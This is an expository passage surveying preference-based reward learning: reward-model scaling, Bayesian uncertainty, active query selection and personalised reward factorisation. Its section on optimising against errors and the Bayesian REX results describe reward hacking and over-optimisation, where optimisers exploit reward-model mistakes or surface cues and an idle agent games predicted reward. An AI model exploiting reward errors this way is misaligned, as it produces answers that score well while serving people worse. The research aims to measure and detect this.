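Other research tries to reduce the number of hand-labelled pairs needed. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses how strongly people prefer an answer, as well as which answer they prefer, and matches ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. *WildReward* (2026) uses no hand-labelled pairs. It trains reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on ordinary conversations with users, and they perform about as well as conventional reward models.

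### Why more data helps here

Twenty-six million answers contain at most 26 million bits, or about 0.003 bits for each parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model, which is too little to determine all the parameters. But the model has already learned to represent grammar, facts, tone and working code through pretraining on text prediction, so a designer doesn't have to write these features. The comparisons mainly need to teach the model which of them people value.

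The WorldPM experiments support this explanation. Wang and colleagues took pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained one model on 800,000 pairs from across the site and another on pairs from only its mathematics board. The two models scored within 2.5 points of each other on five sets of general preference tests. People voting on mathematics answers apparently reward qualities, such as clarity, that also matter in other kinds of answers.

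Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs. Models of all sizes got steadily better at spotting answers that contained errors or were off topic. On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, the larger models improved on more tests. Performance on subjective preferences did not clearly improve with scale. They suggest that some of these subjective tests favour a particular style, such as longer answers, while style affects the reward model's scores less as the model grows.

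A shared reward model also needs fewer answers per user. If a product has 100 million users, 26 million comparisons are about one for every four users. A system that learns four driving weights separately for each person would need 70 answers from every driver. However, a shared model works only to the extent that people want the same thing.

### What a network gives up

The first disadvantage of scaling up to a large reward network is losing a usable posterior over its parameters. Storing 1,000 samples of an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter would take 16 terabytes, and a Metropolis sampler would have to run the model on the whole dataset at every step. An ordinary reward model therefore gives one number per answer, with no indication of how reliable it is, although researchers are working on better uncertainty estimates for networks.

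A single number also can't represent disagreement between users. Suppose that 60% of users always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The best-fitting reward scores short answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, the same as it would for one person who chose short answers 60% of the time. A language model optimised for this reward would give everyone short answers.

Such splits are common. In one dataset that Wang and colleagues analysed for *Diffusion Reward Models*, people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, and their ratings of the same answer differed by at least two points in 43% of cases. In another, for 46% of the pairs, people disagreed about which of the two was better.

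*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict individual preferences. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, was right less than 76% of the time in each of three areas of life. Larger models were not consistently better. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse than its 7-billion-parameter version in all three areas.

The weights of a reward network can't be read directly either. When a reward uses four driving features, a designer can see that the weight on distance is negative and suspect a mistake. A reward network has no parameter labelled "length" or "politeness", so finding the same kind of mistake requires experiments. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) examines reward models that have learned to rely on surface cues because those cues predict the preferred answer in the training data.

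In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the earlier 70-billion-parameter model picked the better answer 92% of the time when that answer also had the more appealing style, but only 54% of the time, close to guessing, when the worse answer had the more appealing style. The accuracy of the best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs fell only from 97% to 86.5%. Better data can therefore reduce the problem, but someone has to think to test for it.

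Scaling up also makes it harder for one person to teach the system from scratch. An hour can be enough when the network is small and the behaviour is easy to recognise, as with the backflips. But at 30 seconds per text comparison, one person would need 667 hours to label even the 80,000-pair dataset.

### Optimising against the errors

Any learned reward is wrong somewhere, and optimisation tends to find the places where it is too high. Suppose that one answer in every 1,000 is bad but contains something the reward model greatly overrates. Best-of-16 sampling draws such an answer 1.6% of the time, and otherwise picks the best of 16 ordinary answers. With 1,000 candidates the chance rises to 63%, and with 8,192 the sampler almost always finds one and picks it. The predicted reward keeps rising but the true reward eventually falls, which is called reward over-optimisation.

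Researchers measure optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, K, which shows how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-N sampling, the usual value is

K = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 8.0 for 8,192. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe an influential 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for people. As optimisation increased, the gold reward first grew with the square root of K, then declined.

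Aouad and colleagues ask how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, the improvement over the original model is at most

σ √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and a system has no information about the rest. The best it can do is pick the top answer among the relevant ones it has data on, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows only as √(2 ln n). Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may exploit errors instead.

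Tests of the formula used 600 to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. With error-free answers, a straight line in √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best reward achieved. For the smallest model, a line in ln M fitted about equally well. Returns diminish quickly under either fit. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

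The good fit is somewhat surprising, because the theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about any other answer, while pretrained models are useful because they generalise from one answer to another. The formula may therefore fit the tested range well even if the theory is not the right explanation. The experiments also used no human raters or reinforcement learning.

Larger reward models reduce over-optimisation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that they lead to higher gold rewards, while the size of the model being optimised made little difference in the one study that compared two sizes. But *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still found a reward hacking rate of 11.9% in its best case, which combined a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward.

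*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, degrade in a similar way. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback, much as Christiano and colleagues did, slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less. According to the survey, reward models that write out their reasoning before judging do better on validation tests than those that don't, but often do worse once another model is trained against them.

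A reward that depends only on a short list of features gives an optimiser fewer errors to exploit. But if the list leaves out gentle braking, the planner can still make the ride worse while increasing the learned reward.

### Side by side

The table separates small networks for a single task from reward models built on language models, because their costs are so different.

| | A few feature weights | Small reward network | Language-model reward model |
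|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A handful of numbers per trajectory | Raw states or images | A prompt and an answer |
| Who supplies the knowledge | The designer, by writing features | The raters, often following written instructions | Pretraining, plus many raters |
| Comparisons | About 70 to 100 per person for driving and tossing | 50 to 5,500 per task | 80,000 to 26 million, shared by all users |
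| Computation per query | About 3 seconds in batches of ten, up to minutes one at a time | Three networks compare ten candidate pairs for each one shown | None while a rater waits, because the pairs already exist |
| Code to build and maintain | Simulator, features, sampler and query optimiser, with new features for each task | Simulator, reinforcement learning and a labelling system that runs during training | Standard training code, plus a large effort to collect and check data |
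| Uncertainty | Full posterior, but misleading if a feature is missing | Rough, from disagreement between networks | Usually none |
| Typical failure | Credits a listed feature with the effect of a missing one | Rewards behaviour unlike anything in the clips | Rewards surface cues and averages over people who disagree |

The comparison counts come from different tasks with different standards of success, so they don't show which method learns faster. A fair test would use the same task and the same people for both methods. Two experiments described earlier come close. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues compared taught features with a neural network, but the network learned from demonstrations. Handa and colleagues found that, given the same answers, a linear model predicted people's choices of news articles better than GPT-4, but they did not train GPT-4 on comparisons.

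Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks would suit such a test. The researchers note that the true rewards were all quadratic functions of the network's inputs, so a simpler model would have been enough. With 20 inputs, a general quadratic reward has 230 weights. By the counting argument for linear rewards, finding the direction of these weights to within 10° takes at least 580 answers, not far below the 700 they used. An engineer who knew that only speed and height mattered could write two features, and the minimum would drop to five answers. Most of the saving would therefore come from knowing which features matter rather than from using a linear model.

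## Bayesian uncertainty for reward networks

A posterior over reward networks would let a system choose which questions to ask and recognise behaviour whose high predicted reward is uncertain. The simplest posterior would be a normal distribution over the network's parameters, which needs a covariance matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Christiano and colleagues' reward networks for robot tasks have 5,600 parameters, so the matrix would have 31 million entries, which a laptop can store. For a reward model with 8 billion parameters, the matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries and fill 128 million terabytes at two bytes per entry. Researchers therefore keep most of the network fixed and infer a distribution over a much smaller set of numbers.

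### Sampling only the last layer

If all but the last layer of a reward network stay fixed, the last layer's inputs serve as features, and learning that layer's weights is the familiar linear problem.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to learn Atari games from ranked demonstrations. Its method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to summarise each game screen in 64 numbers. Most of this training needs no preferences. The network learns to use the summaries to infer which action the player took, predict the next screen, estimate how far apart in time two screens were, and reconstruct the original image. It also learns to rank the demonstrations. The method then freezes everything except the 64 weights of the last layer and samples those by Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of methods that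 includes the Metropolis algorithm.

Freezing the features makes sampling fast. The reward of a whole demonstration is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of the features over all its screens, and the computer calculates each demonstration's Φ only once. With 12 demonstrations, testing a new w takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications instead of another run of the network on every screen. A laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes without using its graphics processor. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample, because it has to train an agent for every reward it considers.

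Twelve ranked demonstrations make 66 pairs, but a ranking of 12 items carries at most 29 bits. By the counting argument for linear rewards, finding the direction of 64 weights to within 18° takes at least 107 answers, so the ranking leaves many different rewards plausible. Even so, when Brown and colleagues trained agents on the average of the sampled rewards, the agents beat the best demonstration in all five games. In Breakout they scored 391 on average, compared with 32 for the best demonstration and 221 for an agent trained on a single reward network fitted to the same rankings. The single-network agents did better in Enduro and Seaquest.

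The posterior also helps detect reward hacking. In the table, the 5th percentile is the total reward that an agent exceeds under 95% of the sampled reward functions.

| Game and agent | Average predicted reward | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, partly trained on the true score | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, partly trained on the true score | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
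| Breakout, trained on the most probable learned reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, an agent that does nothing survives until the emulator stops the game after almost 100,000 steps, and it collects a little predicted reward at each one. Its average predicted return is therefore very high, but its 5th percentile is very low. In Breakout, however, the agent with by far the best true score has the worst 5th percentile. It had reached rows of bricks that appeared in none of the demonstrations, so the rankings gave little evidence about whether hitting them was good. A low percentile therefore means the behaviour is unfamiliar, which isn't always bad. Adding one game by the good agent, ranked above the 12 demonstrations, and one by the idle agent, ranked below them, raised the good agent's 5th percentile to 289 and lowered the idle agent's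 average to −5.

The frozen layers limit what this kind of posterior can cover. If the 64 numbers don't encode something that matters to the person, every sampled reward omits it, and the samples may agree for that reason alone. This is the same problem as with the braking passenger, but here nobody wrote the list of features, so nobody can read it to see what is missing.

### Moving the whole network in 200 directions

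PreferenceEKF, which Zhou and Bıyık introduced in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, lets every parameter in the network vary, but only along a limited number of directions. Each direction changes many parameters at once in fixed proportions, like a slider on a mixing desk that moves many channels together. In symbols,

θ = θ* + A·z,

where θ is the full list of parameters, θ* is a starting point, z is a list of 200 slider positions and the columns of A are the directions. The posterior is a normal distribution over z. Its covariance matrix has 40,000 entries, however large the network is.

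To find the directions, Zhou and Bıyık first train the network on eight comparisons with 420 steps of gradient descent, each of which changes the parameters slightly. They discard the first 20 versions of the network and keep every second one after that, which leaves 200. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which these versions differ most. The last version becomes θ*. The method can use random directions instead, and then it needs no initial comparisons. In a test on one task, random directions did worse when there were few of them but caught up as the number grew.

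The belief about z starts at zero with the same variance in every direction. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates it. Engineers normally use Kalman filters to track something they can't observe directly, such as the exact position of an aircraft, from a series of noisy measurements. Here z is the hidden quantity and each answer is a measurement. The "extended" version handles a curved relationship, such as the logistic choice model, by replacing it with a straight line near the current estimate. With μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of the belief, the update is

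S = HΣHᵀ + V,

K = ΣHᵀ / S,

new μ = μ + K(y − p),

new Σ = Σ − K S Kᵀ.

Here p is the predicted probability that the person picks A, and y is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. H is the slope of p with respect to z, and V is the assumed noise in the answers. K sets how far a surprising answer moves the belief.

Suppose there is only one slider, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward of A exceeds that of B by 2z. The predicted probability is 0.5 and its slope is 0.5. With V = 0.07, the value Zhou and Bıyık use, S is 0.32 and K is 1.56. If the person picks A, the mean moves to 0.78 and the variance falls to 0.22. The researchers redraw the straight line around the new estimate five times, which gives a mean of about 0.76 and a variance of 0.45. Exact Bayesian updating with the logistic model would give 0.61 and 0.63, so the filter is somewhat overconfident in this example. The researchers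 found that when they assumed too little noise, predictions improved for a few answers and then got worse, and when they assumed too much, the network barely learned.

To choose a question from a pool of 150,000 pairs of clips, the system draws 100 values of z, turns each into a complete network and uses the networks' predictions in the usual formula for information gain. Each answer needs only one update, with no retraining on earlier answers.

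### What 60 questions achieved

Zhou and Bıyık tested the method on 12 tasks built from recorded data, including simulated walking, twirling a pen with a robot hand and navigating a maze. Each system received the eight initial comparisons and then generated 60 queries about 50-step clips. A program answered them according to the true reward, but roughly 5–15% of the answers were wrong. The small reward networks had two hidden layers of 64 units.

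Zhou and Bıyık compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty. All five methods chose questions by information gain. PreferenceEKF predicted new answers significantly better than an ensemble of five networks, a Laplace approximation, or dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to produce varied predictions (p < 0.001 for each). Its lead over last-layer sampling was not significant (p = 0.064). Part of its advantage was present before the methods chose their first question, because it often started with better predictions. Zhou and Bıyık suggest that the other methods had overfitted the eight initial comparisons.

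PreferenceEKF's clearest advantage was speed. It was roughly five times faster than the ensemble and over 40 times faster than last-layer sampling. Its active version took 12 minutes, whereas active last-layer sampling took 13 hours. Last-layer sampling can be fast, as Bayesian REX shows, but a system that asks one question at a time has to sample again after every answer, and repeating even a five-minute job 60 times takes five hours. The rival methods also reprocessed all the earlier answers at each update. When the researchers reduced this work to match PreferenceEKF's, the methods that use gradient descent failed to learn. Last-layer sampling still learned well but remained slower.

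Choosing questions actively, however, improved PreferenceEKF only slightly over choosing them at random, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.077). The gain for the ensemble was about 12 times as large (p < 0.001), though even the active ensemble did worse than PreferenceEKF. A method that already learns well from random questions has less to gain from selecting them. Active PreferenceEKF also didn't beat its random version with two other selection rules, ensemble disagreement and the entropy of the predicted answer.

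Zhou and Bıyık also checked calibration, or whether predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. On one walking task, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods. It came second to the active ensemble on the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities.

Better predictions did not lead to better behaviour. Agents trained on the recorded data with the learned rewards performed about equally well across all five active methods, and they matched or fell slightly behind agents trained on the true reward. The result shows that 68 comparisons can be enough to learn a useful reward in this setting, but it gives no reason to expect better behaviour from PreferenceEKF than from the other four methods.

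The method assumes a single person with consistent preferences. When Zhou and Bıyık used real answers that an earlier project collected from many people, none of the five methods predicted them well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Bıyık attribute this to differences between the people.

Images are also difficult, because the computation needed for the update grows with the cube of the input size, and a clip of ten small colour images contains 211,680 numbers. The researchers used a pretrained image network to reduce each clip to 512 numbers, adapted that network on 150 comparisons, and then applied the filter only to the layers above it. On three image tasks, this worked about as well as an ensemble.

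Zhou and Bıyık say it is unclear whether the method would work for the largest reward models. Storage would be one obstacle. The covariance matrix stays small, but A has a row for every parameter, so storing 200 directions for an 8-billion-parameter model would take 3.2 terabytes.

### Shrinking the problem in a language model

Developers often fine-tune language models with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices. At a typical width of eight, these have 65,536 parameters in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original layer. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies a Laplace approximation to the added parameters to estimate the uncertainty of each reward.

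That work uses uncertainty to reduce over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling rather than to choose questions. An answer that the reward model greatly overrates often looks unlike the training data, so its reward should be uncertain as well as high. Accounting for that uncertainty makes the sampler less likely to pick the answer, much as the 5th percentile exposed the idle agent in Beam Rider. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead infers a distribution over the reward from a few examples supplied when someone uses the model.

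For choosing questions, the last layer is again the easiest place to start. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, borrowed a method that statisticians developed for planning experiments. They describe a set of comparisons by its Fisher information,

F = Σ p(1 − p) ψψᵀ,

where ψ is the difference between the last-layer features of the two answers and p is the current prediction that the person will pick the first one. With enough data, the inverse of F is close to the covariance matrix of the posterior over the last layer's weights. The system therefore looks for the batch of questions that gives F the largest determinant, which statisticians call a D-optimal design.

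The formula favours pairs that differ clearly without being too easy to judge. If two answers differ only along the direction of the current weights, and those weights have length one, the pair contributes x²p(1 − p), where x is the reward gap. This is 0.06 for a gap of 0.5, 0.44 for a gap of 2.4 and 0.09 for a gap of 6. The best gap is about 2.4, where the model already gives one answer a 92% chance of being preferred. Picking the pairs closest to 50–50 would miss these pairs. The determinant is also larger for varied batches, because a batch that covers only some directions leaves it close to zero.

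Shen and colleagues trained small reward networks on the fixed outputs of three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they selected between 125 and 1,000 comparisons from about 20,000, using an existing reward model to label them. D-optimal selection was better and more stable than the other methods they tested, and small batches worked best. Retraining the network on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes. The researchers acknowledge that the approach depends on the language model's features already being informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) continues this line of work with a problem-dependent guarantee on the number of labels.

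An epistemic neural network represents uncertainty with an extra input. Each value of that input stands for one plausible reward function, so the spread of an answer's rewards across these values shows how uncertain its reward is. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, built one from ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. Training pulls each of the ten back towards its own random starting values, which stops them from all becoming the same.

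### Evidence for choosing the comparisons

Dwaracherla and colleagues used these ten networks to choose which answers to compare. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers and the system picked two. A larger reward model, based on Gemini Pro, simulated the human rater. To track progress, the researchers used the learned reward to pick the best of 100 answers, then measured how often the same simulated rater would prefer that answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

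Two of the selection rules tested use the uncertainty. Infomax picks the pair for which the networks' predictions vary most, a form of ensemble disagreement. Double Thompson sampling draws two of the ten networks at random and takes the answer each one scores highest, so that both answers have some chance of being the best. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance reached with 30,000 randomly chosen ones. Infomax did well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it selects answers that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor. The best rule without uncertainty estimates also needed far more comparisons than double Thompson sampling.

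*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) went further by updating the language model as preferences came in. It used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and gave its reward model 100 extra heads, small networks that each compute a reward from the same internal representation. The heads and other additions increased the number of parameters by less than 5%. For each prompt, Gemma wrote 16 responses, and the system asked about the pair on which the heads disagreed most.

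For example, one prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A reward model would learn almost nothing about which judgement people prefer from a choice between the first two.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000. Choosing the pairs accounted for only part of this reduction. The conventional system collected all its comparisons from the original language model, while the new one kept collecting them from the model as it improved. Asghari and colleagues also tested continuous updating with random pairs, which did much better than the conventional system, and active selection improved the results further.

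They also project a thousandfold saving in data, in which a million chosen comparisons would be as useful as a billion conventional ones. Unlike the tenfold saving, which was measured, this figure is a guess based on extending two fitted curves. The longest experiments used 200,000 comparisons, so the projection assumes that the conventional system's curve holds for 5,000 times as much data.

### Evidence that random comparisons are enough

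In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared many selection rules on the same prompts. Thirty language models of different sizes answered each prompt, an epistemic network estimated the quality of the answers, and a rule picked two of them for a large language model to judge. The researchers used the resulting comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on scales from 0 to 1.

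| How the system picks the two answers | Answers judged per prompt | Fine-tuned model, four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
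| Always a large Qwen model over a small one | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling, the winner in 2024, did worse than random selection on both measures. Infomax did worse than random selection for fine-tuning, and its small lead for reward modelling is within what Melikidze and colleagues regard as noise. Of the active rules, which need only two answers judged per prompt, only double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB clearly beat random selection. The researchers devised both rules, which look for a pair with a large gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws two plausible rewards and pairs the best answer under one with the worst answer under the other. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons led to a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random ones.

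The last row suggests that, for fine-tuning, the gain comes mostly from the quality gap between the two answers and not from the uncertainty estimates. The method in that row assumes that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answers better than one with 0.6 billion. It needs no judging or uncertainty estimates, yet it gave the best fine-tuned model. A comparison with a predictable result gives little information about the reward, but it still provides a good example to imitate and a bad one to avoid. Reward modelling is closer to the problem that information gain was designed for. There the fixed Qwen pair did far worse than random selection, and the best active rule beat random selection by 0.06. The Qwen pair's advantage in fine-tuning was also specific to DPO, since it did much worse with two other algorithms.

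Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection. They fine-tuned four language models with up to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the answers to be compared. Their active method picks the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable, then the answer pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implied reward. In tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, this did not consistently increase how often a judge preferred the trained model to its starting point, compared with random selection. Each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

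A large gap in quality helped in one study and not in the other, probably because the candidate answers varied more in the first. Thirty models of different sizes produce some excellent answers and some terrible ones, so it matters which two the system picks, whereas answers from a single model are more alike. The method that Oh and colleagues tested also has no posterior, since it relies on a single model's probabilities. Their result is good evidence against that shortcut, but only weak evidence against information gain or an epistemic network.

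Active selection did show one benefit. In some runs with random pairs, the smallest Gemma model lost much of its general ability while learning to be harmless. Its average benchmark accuracy fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points with two of the judges, though results varied hugely between runs. Its accuracy barely changed with active selection. The stronger models were less prone to such collapses, so selection made less difference to them.

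The same experiments cast some doubt on the more favourable studies. A weak reward model used as the judge often preferred the trained model more than 90% of the time, even though that model's benchmark accuracy had dropped by over ten points. Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al. each measured success with the simulated rater that had supplied the answers. Their raters were much stronger than the weak judge, but a system that learns a rater's preferences faster will also learn its mistakes faster. The rater in the 2024 experiments agreed with real people's choices about 75% of the time.

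None of these language-model experiments collected new answers from people, which affects their costs as well as their results. When another language model supplies the labels, extra random comparisons are cheap, so a selection method that makes each round 20 times slower is hard to justify. But if the labels have to come from doctors or lawyers, avoiding nine comparisons out of ten could save enough money to pay for a great deal of computing.

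## A few weights per person on top of a large model

One person can give only a few comparisons, but many people together can give millions. Several research groups have therefore split the work in two. A large model learns a short list of features from many people's answers, and a few answers from a new person then set that person's weights. In symbols,

r(x, user) = w_user·φ(x),

where x is a prompt together with an answer to it. A neural network that everyone shares computes φ(x), typically 6 to 32 numbers, and each person has their own list of weights of the same length.

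This design could avoid averaging over people who disagree. If one feature is length, users who prefer short answers have a negative weight on it and users who prefer long answers have a positive one, so a system that knows a user's weight can give that user answers of the length they prefer.

### The new person's part of the problem

Training requires comparisons labelled with the rater's ID. It adjusts the network and all the raters' weights together to make the observed answers as probable as possible under the logistic model.

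For a new person, the system freezes the network and uses it to compute the feature difference ψ for each pair. The logistic model then applies as in the driving task. Only the entries of w are unknown, so finding the best-fitting w is ordinary logistic regression. The system could also sample w from a posterior and choose questions by information gain.

The counting argument for linear rewards also applies to these per-person weights. Getting within about 18° of a person's true weights takes at least 13 answers with 8 features and at least about 53 with 32. A system can need fewer answers only if it starts with information about which weights are common.

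### More answers or more raters

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analysed how much data the training stage needs. They work at Google DeepMind and call their version a reward-feature model (RFM). Suppose that m raters, drawn at random from the population, each answer n questions. For any fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between its average error on these answers and its average error over the whole population is at most

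(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], with g = ln(2/δ).

The error is on a scale from 0 to 1. W is the variance of the error within one rater's answers, averaged over raters, and B is the variance of the average error across raters. Collecting more answers per rater reduces only the effect of W, while adding raters reduces the effects of both.

For example, if W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.062 with 60 raters who answer 100 questions each. Unlimited answers from the same 60 people would lower it only to 0.061. Collecting 6,000 answers, one from each of 6,000 people, would lower it to 0.008.

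For a fixed budget, the formula therefore favours one answer per rater. But if nobody answers twice, the data can't show whether two people disagree because of taste or because one of them clicked carelessly. When Barreto and colleagues extend their analysis to the full two-stage method, each rater also has to supply a separate set of answers for fitting the weights. The answers can't determine more features than there are raters, because 20 raters, for example, have at most 20 independent reward functions.

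Barreto and colleagues also point out that if everyone has the same preferences, a model with personal weights can't do better than a shared one and may need more data.

### Thirteen hidden tastes

To test RFM, the researchers invented users who each like or dislike 13 properties of a text, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. There are 8,192 possible users of this kind. In the main experiments, 60 of them answered questions from a dataset of about 61,000 pairs. A version of Gemma with 2 billion parameters learned 32 features from their answers, without access to the 13 properties. The researchers then fitted weights for 500 new users from their answers to randomly chosen questions.

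| Answers from each new user | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single shared reward model, with no personalisation, was right 62.6% of the time. Personal weights were less accurate than this after five answers and clearly more accurate after ten.

Refitting only the last layer of the shared model to ten answers gave 62.9%. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing between raters don't capture how people differ. But the refitted layer had 1,024 weights to fit and RFM had 32, which may explain part of the gap. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with ten of the user's answers in the prompt.

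The simulated users suited RFM well, because their rewards were exact weighted sums and their answers contained no mistakes. A harder test used published reward models as the users. RFM trained on all but one of them and adapted to the last using 50 of its answers. It matched or beat the shared model in most cases, although the researchers had first removed the pairs on which nearly all the reward models agreed.

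### PReF: choosing the questions

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same model under the name PReF and added a way to choose which questions to ask. It used eight features for one dataset and six for another, where adding more helped little.

Training the features and weights together is unstable, partly because doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. PReF therefore starts from a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of answers. A singular value decomposition finds the few patterns that explain most of the table, and PReF uses them as starting values for the features and weights. Training then penalizes long weight vectors. Without either step, results varied much more from run to run.

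For a new person, PReF scores a question by

√(ψᵀ H⁻¹ ψ),

where H is the Fisher information of the questions asked so far, as in D-optimal design, plus β times the identity matrix, and β is the strength of the penalty. This resembles the rule that Zhu and colleagues suggest, except that a past question counts for less if its answer was predictable. PReF can also work out which ψ would be ideal and then steer a language model to write two answers that differ in that way. In simulation, 15 questions chosen by this rule were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

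Most of the tests used GPT-4o to simulate users. With fewer than ten answers per new user, PReF improved on a single shared reward by 10–15% in ROC AUC, a standard measure of how well a model predicts choices. Some of these simulated users had profiles from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The real participants had also written instructions for how they wanted a language model to behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time, while PReF's responses did so 77% of the time after five comparisons.

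Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each made 15 comparisons to set their weights and 15 more between a personalised answer and GPT-4o's default one. The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. But no volunteer saw answers chosen with the average person's weights, so some of the gain may come from changes that nearly everyone liked, and the study can't show how much came from personalisation.

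### LoRe and the corrected results

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) greatly reduces the computation needed for the training stage. It keeps an existing reward model frozen and learns only a linear map from that model's 4,096 internal numbers to between 2 and 50 features, with the number of features chosen by validation. Each person's weights must be zero or more and add up to one. LoRe has no rule for choosing questions and uses whatever answers are available. In the published tests, it used about four answers per new person on PRISM, nine on PersonalLLM and 50 on TL;DR.

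LoRe's published results were impressive but wrong. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that LoRe's developers told them a bug in the data preparation had affected the accuracies. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) also reran LoRe, on a smaller language model, alongside a new method called VRF in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The table shows accuracy for people who were not in the training data.

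| Dataset and source of the results | Shared model | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, published with LoRe | 86.4% | 93.3% | – |
| PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| TL;DR, published with LoRe | 64.3% | 66.7% | – |
| TL;DR, Lee and colleagues | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM, published with LoRe | 61.0% | 71.0% | – |
| PRISM, Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

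The PersonalLLM users are simulated mixtures of ten reward models, and these rows use the most diverse group. TL;DR and PRISM contain real people's choices. LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM disappears in the new results. PReF scored 81.1% on PersonalLLM, well below the shared model, but the fixed dataset prevented it from generating its own questions.

VRF represents each person by a normal distribution instead of a single point. A network turns each answer into an estimate with its own variance, and VRF combines the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. If one answer gives an estimate of 1 with variance 1 and another gives 3 with variance 3, the combined estimate is 1.5 with variance 0.75. VRF then compares this distribution with those of its shared features (eight of them on PRISM) to set the person's weights. This step takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with roughly 100 milliseconds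 for methods that run an optimiser.

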